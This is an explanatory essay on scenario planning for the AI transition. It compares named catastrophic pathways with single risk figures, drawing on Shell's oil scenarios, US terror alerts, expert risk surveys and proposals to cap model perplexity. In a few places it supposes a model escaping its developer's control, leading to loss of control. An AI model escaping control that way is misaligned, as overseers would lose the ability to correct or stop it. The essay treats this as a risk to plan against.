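# Scenario planning for the AI transition: preparing for named catastrophic pathways rather than a single risk level

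## Scenarios, forecasts and the AI transition

Scenario planning is a family of methods for preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several different accounts of what could happen and check how a plan would fare in each. Herman Kahn, an American strategist, developed the approach in the 1950s while studying nuclear war, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Researchers now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence.

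The *AI transition* is the passage from today's society to one that AI has changed as deeply as farming or industry changed earlier ones. The term has no settled definition. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI risk, made this comparison in 2024 when describing the effects of AI systems that match or surpass people at every kind of mental work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading developers, say they aim to build such systems. Convergence Analysis considered futures in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years to be among the most dangerous, because society would have little time to adapt. More than two and a half of those ten years had passed by December 2026.

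An organisation can plan for a single overall level of risk from AI, or for particular chains of events, such as an attack on a power grid or a model escaping its developer's control. The two approaches need different terms, which people often confuse.

### The main terms

A *forecast* states how likely an event is, in a form that someone can later score against what happened. "There is a 10 per cent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut power to a capital city before 2030" is a forecast. Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are often graded by the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Convergence Analysis cites a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus,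 which is modestly better than answering 50 per cent every time. The AI transition is hard to forecast partly because good forecasters begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and there has been no earlier AI transition from which to calculate one.

A *scenario* describes one way events could unfold. Planners use it to test a plan rather than to predict what will happen. For example, a scenario might suppose that in 2029 the leading AI companies agree to stop releasing their strongest models, while freely downloadable models of nearly the same ability keep spreading. A ministry could then ask whether its AI rules would still work, and the answer could be useful even if the agreement never happens.

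Scenarios and forecasts are less distinct than many practitioners would like. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, drew on more than a hundred scenario projects and argued for attaching probabilities in some settings. Executives tend to favour scenarios they find attractive, and a probability makes them consider likely ones they dislike. Shell's planners refused to attach probabilities, partly because a number makes a plausible story look like a prediction. Both worries are reasonable. A scenario with a probability attached includes a forecast, and readers can judge the scenario and the forecast separately.

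An *aggregate risk level* is a single figure or grade that sums up many dangers, such as "a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction this century". A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and with what means. For example, it might describe a criminal group that has stolen a capable model and plans to use it to break into poorly protected water companies. A *named pathway* is a scenario that traces a specific causal chain from a starting condition to a catastrophe. In the same example, the chain might run from the theft of the model, through break-ins that the companies notice too late, to a region without safe water.

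Usage of the term "threat model" varies. Convergence Analysis applies it to the whole pathway, and only when the pathway ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A massive cyberattack would not qualify. The group concedes that planners cannot safely ignore such lesser disasters, since one might weaken society's ability to deal with the next danger or shock governments into acting. The narrower definition would leave out most of what a power company or a health ministry has to prepare for.

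Lempert, Popper and Bankes, working at the American policy research institute RAND, defined the last term, *deep uncertainty*, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses nearly the same definition. A decision involves deep uncertainty if at least one of three things is unknown or in dispute among the people concerned: how the driving forces fit together, how probable the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The probability of human extinction from AI meets the second condition. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts and forecasters with strong records debated the question for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but the experts' estimates stayed much higher than the forecasters' throughout. A planner who wants a single figure for AI risk therefore has to decide first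 whose estimate to use.

### Whole futures and causal chains

"Scenario" covers two quite different things, and much confusion about planning for AI comes from treating them as one.

In one scenario, AI progress slows. Training larger models is no longer profitable, investment falls, and companies spend the years to 2035 fitting existing models into ordinary business. This scenario describes a whole future, with many features and no particular ending. A government could use it to ask whether, for instance, a large retraining programme for office workers would still make sense.

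Suppose that in this same future a criminal group gets hold of an existing model and uses it to break into several electricity companies. The companies discover the intrusion late, and power stays off for so long that hospitals and water supplies begin to fail. This causal chain to catastrophe depends on a capable enough model, an attacker with access to it, weak defences and slow recovery. Slower progress gives the defenders more time and may make the attack less likely, but it removes none of those conditions. If progress were fast but the electricity companies had secured their networks, this particular attack would fail.

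Convergence Analysis built a grid by combining three timelines for human-level AI, from the economist Anton Korinek, with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, from the AI company Anthropic. Korinek's timelines were business as usual, about twenty years and about five years. The grid has nine cells, each describing a whole future. The attack on the electricity companies could happen in any of them, but it isn't in any of their descriptions. A planner could therefore test a strategy in every cell without considering how a hospital would keep running through a long power cut, while one who traced only the attack would learn nothing about how to cope with human-level AI in five years.

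Both meanings of "scenario" are old. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some envisaged situation, such as the steps by which a local conflict grows into a large war, but also allowed for scenarios that sketch the development of the world as a whole. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history by two former Shell employees, report that the situation at a scenario's final date mattered less at Shell than the logic of the story leading there. Millett therefore oversimplifies in saying that the decisive change came after Kahn, when corporate planners at Shell and General Electric redefined a scenario as an alternative end state, whatever the steps towards it. Scenarios of whole futures also contain sequences of events, so a named pathway differs from them in its narrow scope and its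 fixed, disastrous ending.

The academic definition of a scenario tends to describe a whole future. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and combined their common elements. They define a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the external forces at work in it, which belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. They conclude that the field's supposed confusion over the word is a myth. But they drew mainly on the tradition that descends from Shell, so some of the agreement reflects their choice of sources. A single chain of events leading to a catastrophe, written without alternatives, would not meet the last part of their definition, though emergency planners could still use it.

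### From nuclear war to oil

Kahn developed scenarios at RAND, where, according to Millett, he used them to convince the US Air Force that a nuclear confrontation could end very differently depending on the sequence of events. The term "scenario" came from Hollywood, which had replaced it with "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the older word because it sounded more dignified. Kahn apparently liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

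Nuclear strategists had almost no history to learn from, so Kahn proposed using scenarios as artificial case histories to partly fill the gap. The same reasoning applies to AI. Kahn also answered two objections that critics still raise. The first is that only a paranoid mind could invent such crises, and he replied that planners have a duty to think about how things go wrong. The second is that scenarios lose touch with reality. He replied that nobody can be sure of this when the future is unknown, and that critics should attack particular scenarios rather than the method. This second reply shields the method too much from criticism. If nobody can say that a scenario is unrealistic, it is also hard to say that it is realistic, and plausibility becomes a matter of what the audience will accept.

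Shell adopted the approach because its forecasts did not extend far enough ahead. In 1965 it had introduced a computerised six-year planning system, which assumed a familiar world of "more of the same", as Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios*. Jefferson (2022), a former Shell chief economist, writes in the memoir *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that in January 1971 the company's planners still could not imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Pierre Wack, who had headed planning at Shell's French subsidiary, joined the London planning group in 1971. He and Ted Newland, who had started the company's long-term studies, came to define scenario planning at Shell.

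In their first attempt, Wack's team offered managers four scenarios, ranging from a future without surprises to one with much more coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent and quantified, but the managers could not use them to make any decisions.

For the second attempt, the team went through the oil-exporting countries one at a time and asked what each government would want. Demand was about to use up the world's spare production capacity, so the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East. No exporter had both very large reserves and the ability to spend the income from pumping at full speed. Saudi Arabia, for example, would do better to leave oil in the ground. Production would then fall short of demand, and the price would jump.

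In September 1972 Wack and his colleagues presented Shell's top management with three scenarios that had the same oil shortage but different responses, in which private companies would cope, governments would intervene, or nobody would find a solution. A second group of scenarios assumed that there would somehow be enough oil. The planners nicknamed one of these "three miracles" because it needed huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters happy to run down their reserves, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. They included it to show managers how much they were taking for granted in their ordinary expectations.

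The first group closely resembles a named pathway. It went from a starting condition, through the motives of identifiable governments, to a specific disruption. The whole futures came afterwards and described different ways of living with that disruption.

### What Shell did and did not foresee

The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, during a war in the Middle East. Shell's planners were largely right about the cause, since producers did use a tight market to restrict supply. But they had expected the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and they underestimated the price. Jefferson reports that the highest figure in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, in a scenario titled "Energy Crisis". *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based on Wack's papers and British government archives, records that prices quadrupled. Jefferson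 remembers privately telling a Shell chairman to expect $10 to $12, though he was recalling this some fifty years later. Wack concedes that even in 1973 the team did not know when the disruption would come, how high prices would go or how the players would react.

The scenarios also had less influence inside Shell than the legend suggests. By Wack's own estimate, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them after the 1972 presentations. The rest were persuaded when the embargo began. Turnbull notes that other companies also warned governments of coming shortages. He reports that another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, though Turnbull himself reads Wack's papers as showing that they did have an influence.

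Accounts differ even on the dates. Wack places "the Rapids", his image of a company about to be swept into turbulent water, in the scenarios of 1973. Jefferson says the term first appeared in a planning book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Wilkinson and Kupers list six scenarios from January 1973 and two more about an energy shortage nine months later, which would be the month of the crisis. Shell's planners did warn of a shortage before it happened, but hindsight may make their warning seem sharper than it was.

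The scenarios could also mislead the company. In one from 1971, coal and nuclear energy gained a much larger share, and in 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of a reactor business, Gulf General Atomics. By 1981, Jefferson writes, Shell had concluded that it could not build the reactor at a profit, and Gulf bought back Shell's stake. Nearly all of this history, good and bad, comes from people who worked at Shell, and there is no similar company without scenarios to compare Shell with.

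For AI planners, the useful part of the case is the difference between the two attempts. Managers could do nothing with four consistent futures, but some acted once they had a chain of causes that ran through countries they knew. They would have learned even less about what to change from a single risk rating for the oil market. Yet Kahn had warned that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on", and Lempert and colleagues add that any choice of a few scenarios from a complex future is ultimately arbitrary. An overall risk level can at least account for dangers that nobody has named. When does planning by named pathway serve an organisation better than planning by overall risk level, and what are its drawbacks?

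## What a single risk figure tells a planner

An overall risk level for AI can be a probability, a clock, a grade or a score. The best known is the probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", and people's estimates of it vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites 99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

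Symbolic clocks represent risk with an image instead of a probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. Its board weighs nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies such as AI, then judges how close to midnight to set the clock. The clock has stood at less than two minutes to midnight since 2020. A planner who sees it move by a few seconds has to read the board's statement to learn which danger grew.

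Governments often prefer grades, such as Britain's five terrorism threat levels, which run from "low" (an attack is highly unlikely) to "critical" (an attack is highly likely in the near future). Companies and ministries also use risk matrices, in which staff rate each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two ratings. A score of 5 can therefore mean a near-certain nuisance or a very unlikely disaster. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, objects that qualitative judgements give no rational basis for comparing risks and generally ignore how one failure makes another more likely. Her example is a "perfect storm" off New England, where three storms converged and did far more damage than they would have one after another.

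### Risk as a list of scenarios

The standard alternative comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the whole set:

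R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Each triplet therefore pairs a scenario with a forecast. Suppose a health ministry lists such triplets for AI-assisted attacks on the electricity supply over one decade. It counts only the decade's worst attack, so at most one of the listed scenarios can occur. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Worst attack of the decade | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
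|---|---|---|---|
| Power off for hours in one city | 10% | 10 | 15% |
| Power off for days in one region | 4% | 500 | 5% |
| Power off for weeks in one region | 0.9% | 20,000 | 1% |
| Power off for weeks nationwide | 0.1% | 500,000 | 0.1% |

The ministry gets the last column by adding up the probabilities from the bottom. If it plots deaths on the horizontal axis and the last column on the vertical axis, the points form a staircase that descends to the right. Each scenario stands for a range of similar events, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the steps and call it the *risk curve*. The curve shows a 1 per cent chance of 20,000 deaths or more.

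The ministry could instead multiply each probability by the number of deaths and add the results, which gives 1 + 20 + 180 + 500 = 701 expected deaths. Yet there is an 85 per cent chance that nobody dies. Most of the total comes from the nationwide blackout, the event with the least evidence behind its probability. If the ministry changed that guess from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the total would rise to 1,201.

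Kaplan and Garrick call the definition of risk as probability times consequence "misleading" because it equates a rare disaster with a common mishap. They prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence. They write that a single number "is not a big enough concept to communicate the idea of risk".

Two dangers with the same expected loss can call for different preparations, especially when the events are extreme. A 10 per cent chance of killing a million people and a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a billion both give an expected 100,000 deaths. A government facing the first danger should assume that it may well have to cope with the event. It can train staff, store medicines and plan for extra hospital beds, and it can count on neighbouring countries for help. Those measures would be far from enough if an eighth of humanity died. Neighbouring countries would be in the same position,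 and the useful preparations would be preventing the event, keeping food and water supplies going, and making sure that some government survived. Someone who cares only about average losses might spend the same amount on each danger, but would still have to buy different things. Paté-Cornell notes that the average is also a poor guide for anyone who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that even one curve was not enough, because analysts are usually unsure how often each scenario would occur. They proposed a family of curves, each with its own level of confidence. The ministry might be 90 per cent confident that a nationwide blackout would happen in no more than one decade in 400, but only 50 per cent confident that it would happen in no more than one in 3,000. Kaplan and Garrick also added a line to the list for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

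### How stable are the figures for AI?

Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must calculate the same risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the months-long debate mentioned earlier, came close to testing this. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the 169 participants, who were subject experts and proven forecasters ("superforecasters"), disagreed most about AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 6 per cent, and the superforecasters at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were roughly 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The participants shared their arguments but not all their background knowledge, so the result does not refute Kaplan and Garrick.

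Track records do not show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Even if one group had clearly done better, that would have shown only that it was better at forecasting three years ahead.

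The wording of a question also changes the answer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and its median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10 per cent. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. When the question about AI advances was limited to the next 100 years, the median was still 5 per cent.

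The figure also depends on which average is used. The mean answer to the question about AI advances was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median of 5 per cent. Newspapers reported the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines presented it as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, though the question also covered disempowerment.

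Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect, found when the tournament's researchers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed almost a millionfold, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they are used to working with numbers. The choice of respondents can also matter a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the AI researchers' question, and the median was around 50 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

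In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 risks separately instead of seeking one total. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk in their field. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent if organisations and governments took no new measures. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5 per cent, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

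These figures look far more alarming than the tournament's, partly because they use a much lower threshold for "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The Delphi experts were also specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and those who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their colleagues.

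The 18 figures cannot be combined into one without knowing how the risks are correlated. If each risk had a 10 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, because an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study is more useful for ranking dangers than for totalling them, though even the ranked categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals misusing ordinary AI tools.

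### The colour-coded terror alert

For nine years, the United States used a single grade to tell the whole country the risk of terrorist attack. The government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. Its five colours ran from green, for low risk, through blue, yellow and orange to red, for severe risk. Each colour came with general protective measures for federal agencies, while states, cities and companies decided for themselves how to respond.

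The national level started at yellow and never went lower. Officials raised it to orange five times in the first two years. They used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. By then they had begun applying the colours to particular industries and places, which made the warnings more useful but meant the country no longer had a single level.

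The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the color-coded terrorism alert system in 2004. It found that some federal agencies and states had learned of changes in the alert level from the news before the Department of Homeland Security told them. Many wanted to know what kind of attack to expect, where and when, and how to respond. A hospital manager who saw the level rise from yellow to orange could not tell whether to prepare for bombs on trains or poison in the water supply.

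In 2009 a task force appointed by the department concluded that the system worked better for officials and industry than for the public, which had largely lost confidence in it. Its members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but agreed that warnings should be more specific and that officials should be more willing to lower the level once a threat had passed.

In April 2011 the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded warnings, which had not told people what to prepare for. Officials would now issue an alert only when they had information about a credible threat. Each alert would describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, recommend what to do, and expire on a stated date. The standard for issuing an alert was so high that the department had issued none by December 2015. It then added "bulletins" to describe broader trends, because officials sometimes had good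 reason to worry without knowing of any particular plot.

### What a total is good for

Some decisions do need a total. A regulator who limits the danger an industry imposes on the public has to state that limit as a number. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a hazardous industry should impose on a member of the public. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament experts' 3 per cent chance of extinction by AI comes to about 1 in 2,600 per year, well above that limit. The superforecasters' 0.4 per cent comes to about 1 in 20,000, below it. The comparison is crude, since societies usually demand stricter limits where everyone could die at once, but it shows that the disagreement between the two groups has practical consequences.

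Saeri and colleagues similarly say that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require action. Five of their 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. A regulator can conclude that something is wrong without trusting the exact figures. Even if the true probabilities were a tenth as high, a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths would still be far more than most industries are allowed to impose.

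Kaplan and Garrick would object to judging a risk by such a limit alone. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes risks only in return for benefits. A large risk may be worth taking if the benefit is large, and even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely. They concede that analysts can reduce risk curves to single numbers to rank them, but "only at the cost of a great loss of information".

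That drawback is sometimes acceptable. A foundation dividing its money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs a common measure, even a rough one. A total can also reveal a danger that separate assessments miss. Suppose an AI company has identified ten independent pathways to catastrophe from its next model and estimates the risk of each at 0.5 per cent. The team responsible for each pathway might consider its own risk low enough to proceed. But the combined risk is almost 5 per cent, and the company should consider that figure when deciding whether to train the model.

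### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing decisions about when to stop partly on a single measure of progress, called perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

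Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. If pₜ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens its *loss* is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better for both. OpenAI published figures that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, to below 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity cannot be less than 1, so these are evidently losses.

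The proposal is attractive in practice because companies whose leaders disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on a limit that each can measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* of 30 November, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

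Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (no relation to the risk analyst discussed above), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Loss therefore misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning.

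Those gains can be large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists pairs of models with their losses and their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. Developers could also change their loss figures by altering how they train or test a model. A limit on loss would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous.

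Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as the overall trend for the best of these models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for those models, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

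Anthropic favours several measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. OpenAI's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give to loss.

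Both companies are looking for a way to pace development, and a measure of capability may be good enough for that, but it does not measure risk. Perplexity describes a model, whereas risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do with it and how well their targets can defend themselves. If criminals stole a model, the danger would rise sharply without any change in the model's perplexity.

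## Why a named pathway is easier to act on

Suppose an AI company discovers that criminals have stolen one of its models. If the company plans only by an overall risk level, it can raise the level, but its staff still have to work out whom to warn and what to do. If it has already traced how such a theft could lead to attacks on water utilities, its staff can start by warning the utilities.

The argument for planning by named pathway has five premises:

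1. A plan needs an owner, a trigger and an action.
2. Protective measures work on particular links in a causal chain.
3. The same effort reduces some dangers much more than others.
4. A measure can lower one danger and raise another.
5. An overall risk level shows none of this.

All five are at least partly true. The last is the weakest, because it holds only when a planner sees the total without the pathways that contribute to it.

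### Owners, triggers and actions

A plan's owner is the person or office that has to act, and its trigger is the event that obliges them to do so. "The ministry will reduce the risk of cyberattacks" has an owner but no trigger and no definite action. "If a water company reports an intruder in its pump controls, the ministry's duty officer will order it to run the pumps by hand" has all three, and it would be hard to write without a particular chain of events in mind.

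Yet a plan based on an overall level can have all three parts too. America's colour-coded terror alerts did, at least for federal agencies. Under OpenAI's proposal, the trigger would be a perplexity limit, the owner the developer, and the action stopping. But the action has to make sense whatever raised the level. Stopping work on a new model might well do so, but searching vehicles at the gates of a government building would not help if the danger was poison in the water supply.

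Some good preparations have no trigger. A hospital with spare beds and well-trained nurses is better off in almost any emergency, and nobody has to decide in advance which emergency to prepare for.

### What psychologists have found about if-then plans

Psychologists studying a similar question in individuals distinguish a goal intention ("I intend to exercise more") from an *implementation intention*, which ties an action to a situation ("If it is 5 p.m. on Monday, I will jog home from work"). Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health behaviour in which people acted on their good intentions only 53 per cent of the time. In one study, 31 per cent of women invited for cervical cancer screening did not make an appointment, although they had strongly intended to go. An implementation intention would have specified when, where and how they would make one.

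If-then plans help people achieve their goals. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan scored on average 0.65 standard deviations higher than people without one. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports that the tests had more than 8,000 participants and that most comparison groups had already set themselves the same goal. The effect therefore came mostly from the plan rather than from having a goal.

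*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a much larger successor, analysed 642 tests and found more varied effects, ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people were highly motivated, and when people rehearsed them.

Gollwitzer developed the idea and co-wrote both analyses, so results from other researchers are useful, and they tend to show smaller effects. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies with nearly 13,000 children. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for self-reported behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 for objectively measured behaviour.

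Evidence that if-then plans help individuals may not apply to a ministry. The plans seem to work because a person who has made one notices the right moment sooner and then acts without having to think it over. In one experiment, people who had planned how to collect a coupon were quicker to recognise words connected with its location, such as "corridor", than people who merely intended to collect it. A ministry has no memory of that kind. The official who wrote the plan may have left, and the one who sees the trigger may have no authority to act. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action* reports that if-then plans also help groups, but a government department is very different from the groups it describes. An AI company may also have a financial reason to argue that the trigger has not occurred, so the if-then commitments it makes in advance depend more on enforcement than on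 anyone's memory.

None of these analyses compared a named pathway with an overall risk level, either. They support writing plans in if-then form, but a planner could also use an overall risk level as the trigger.

### Breaking a link in the chain

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states the second premise in general terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The risk that criminals will misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

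These measures are not interchangeable. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons does nothing about a model that escapes from its developer. Training a model to obey its operators makes an escape less likely, but a perfectly obedient model would be very useful to an operator plotting a coup.

In a simple chain, where every step has to happen, halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the catastrophe. This assumes that the other steps stay the same, but an intelligent attacker will try to change them. Criminals who cannot steal a model may download a slightly weaker one. A planner who has drawn only one route may wrongly believe that blocking it has solved the problem. Looking for a link that many routes share is safer. Slow recovery from a power cut, for instance, increases the damage however the attackers got in. Some harms, such as the gradual decline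 of public institutions, may have no single cause to remove.

### Getting more from the same effort

Suppose a government worries about three AI catastrophes in the coming decade. It estimates a 2 per cent chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, a 5 per cent chance of loss of control, and a 3 per cent chance of a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take power that nobody can then check. All the numbers in this example are invented.

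The government can afford one of two programmes. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would halve the chance of a pandemic, from 2 to 1 per cent. Research on controlling AI would cut the chance of loss of control by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5 per cent. The first programme does twice as much good, even though it addresses the smaller danger.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such numbers are necessary: "scenarios without estimation cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". But the estimates available to a real government are poor. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, scored scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance that they would lead to an existential catastrophe, but says the scores are based on initial intuition. He drew on a 2019 survey in which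 researchers estimated the probabilities of several AI catastrophes and rated their confidence in their own answers at a median of 2 out of 7. Estimates of how much a programme would reduce a danger are probably even less reliable.

Choosing between two programmes may require much less than a full set of probabilities. If one programme halves the chance of a pandemic and the other cuts the chance of loss of control by a tenth, the pandemic programme prevents more catastrophes as long as a pandemic is more than a fifth as likely as loss of control. Someone who puts the two dangers at 2 and 5 per cent should therefore make the same choice as someone who puts them at 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, even though their totals differ tenfold. They still have to agree roughly on how well each programme would work.

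### Trading one danger for another

Some measures against one AI danger make another worse. Amodei gives several examples in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. Taking time to build AI safely could let authoritarian states overtake democracies. The AI tools that democracies need to defend themselves against such states could be turned on their own citizens. Overreacting to the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Martin describes a similar scenario, in which governments introduce surveillance they need to stop terrorists and then gradually extend it to other purposes. He concludes that no single strategy is enough and that many of the risks call for seemingly contradictory approaches.

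The most detailed example concerns a proposal to merge all Western efforts to build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) works through the consequences:

- **Racing between companies** would probably decrease, since the project would have no Western competitors. The improvement might be modest, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition sometimes encourages them to be safer.
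- **Racing with China** could go either way. Pooling computing power might give America a longer lead and more time to be careful, but China might respond by centralising its own efforts.
- **Theft** would probably be harder, since the project would have more money and government help with security. But it would also be a more tempting target.
- **Power** would become more concentrated. No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project's leaders could keep the best systems to themselves.

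Forethought, a research organisation, finds it "very unclear" whether the merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

Better design might remove much of this trade-off, though. The single project could let many companies sell services based on its models, and the law could limit what its leaders may do. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that would have a monopoly on AGI but would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The weakness of such checks is that they depend on policy, which a government can change, whereas rival companies keep each other in check because they have to compete to survive.

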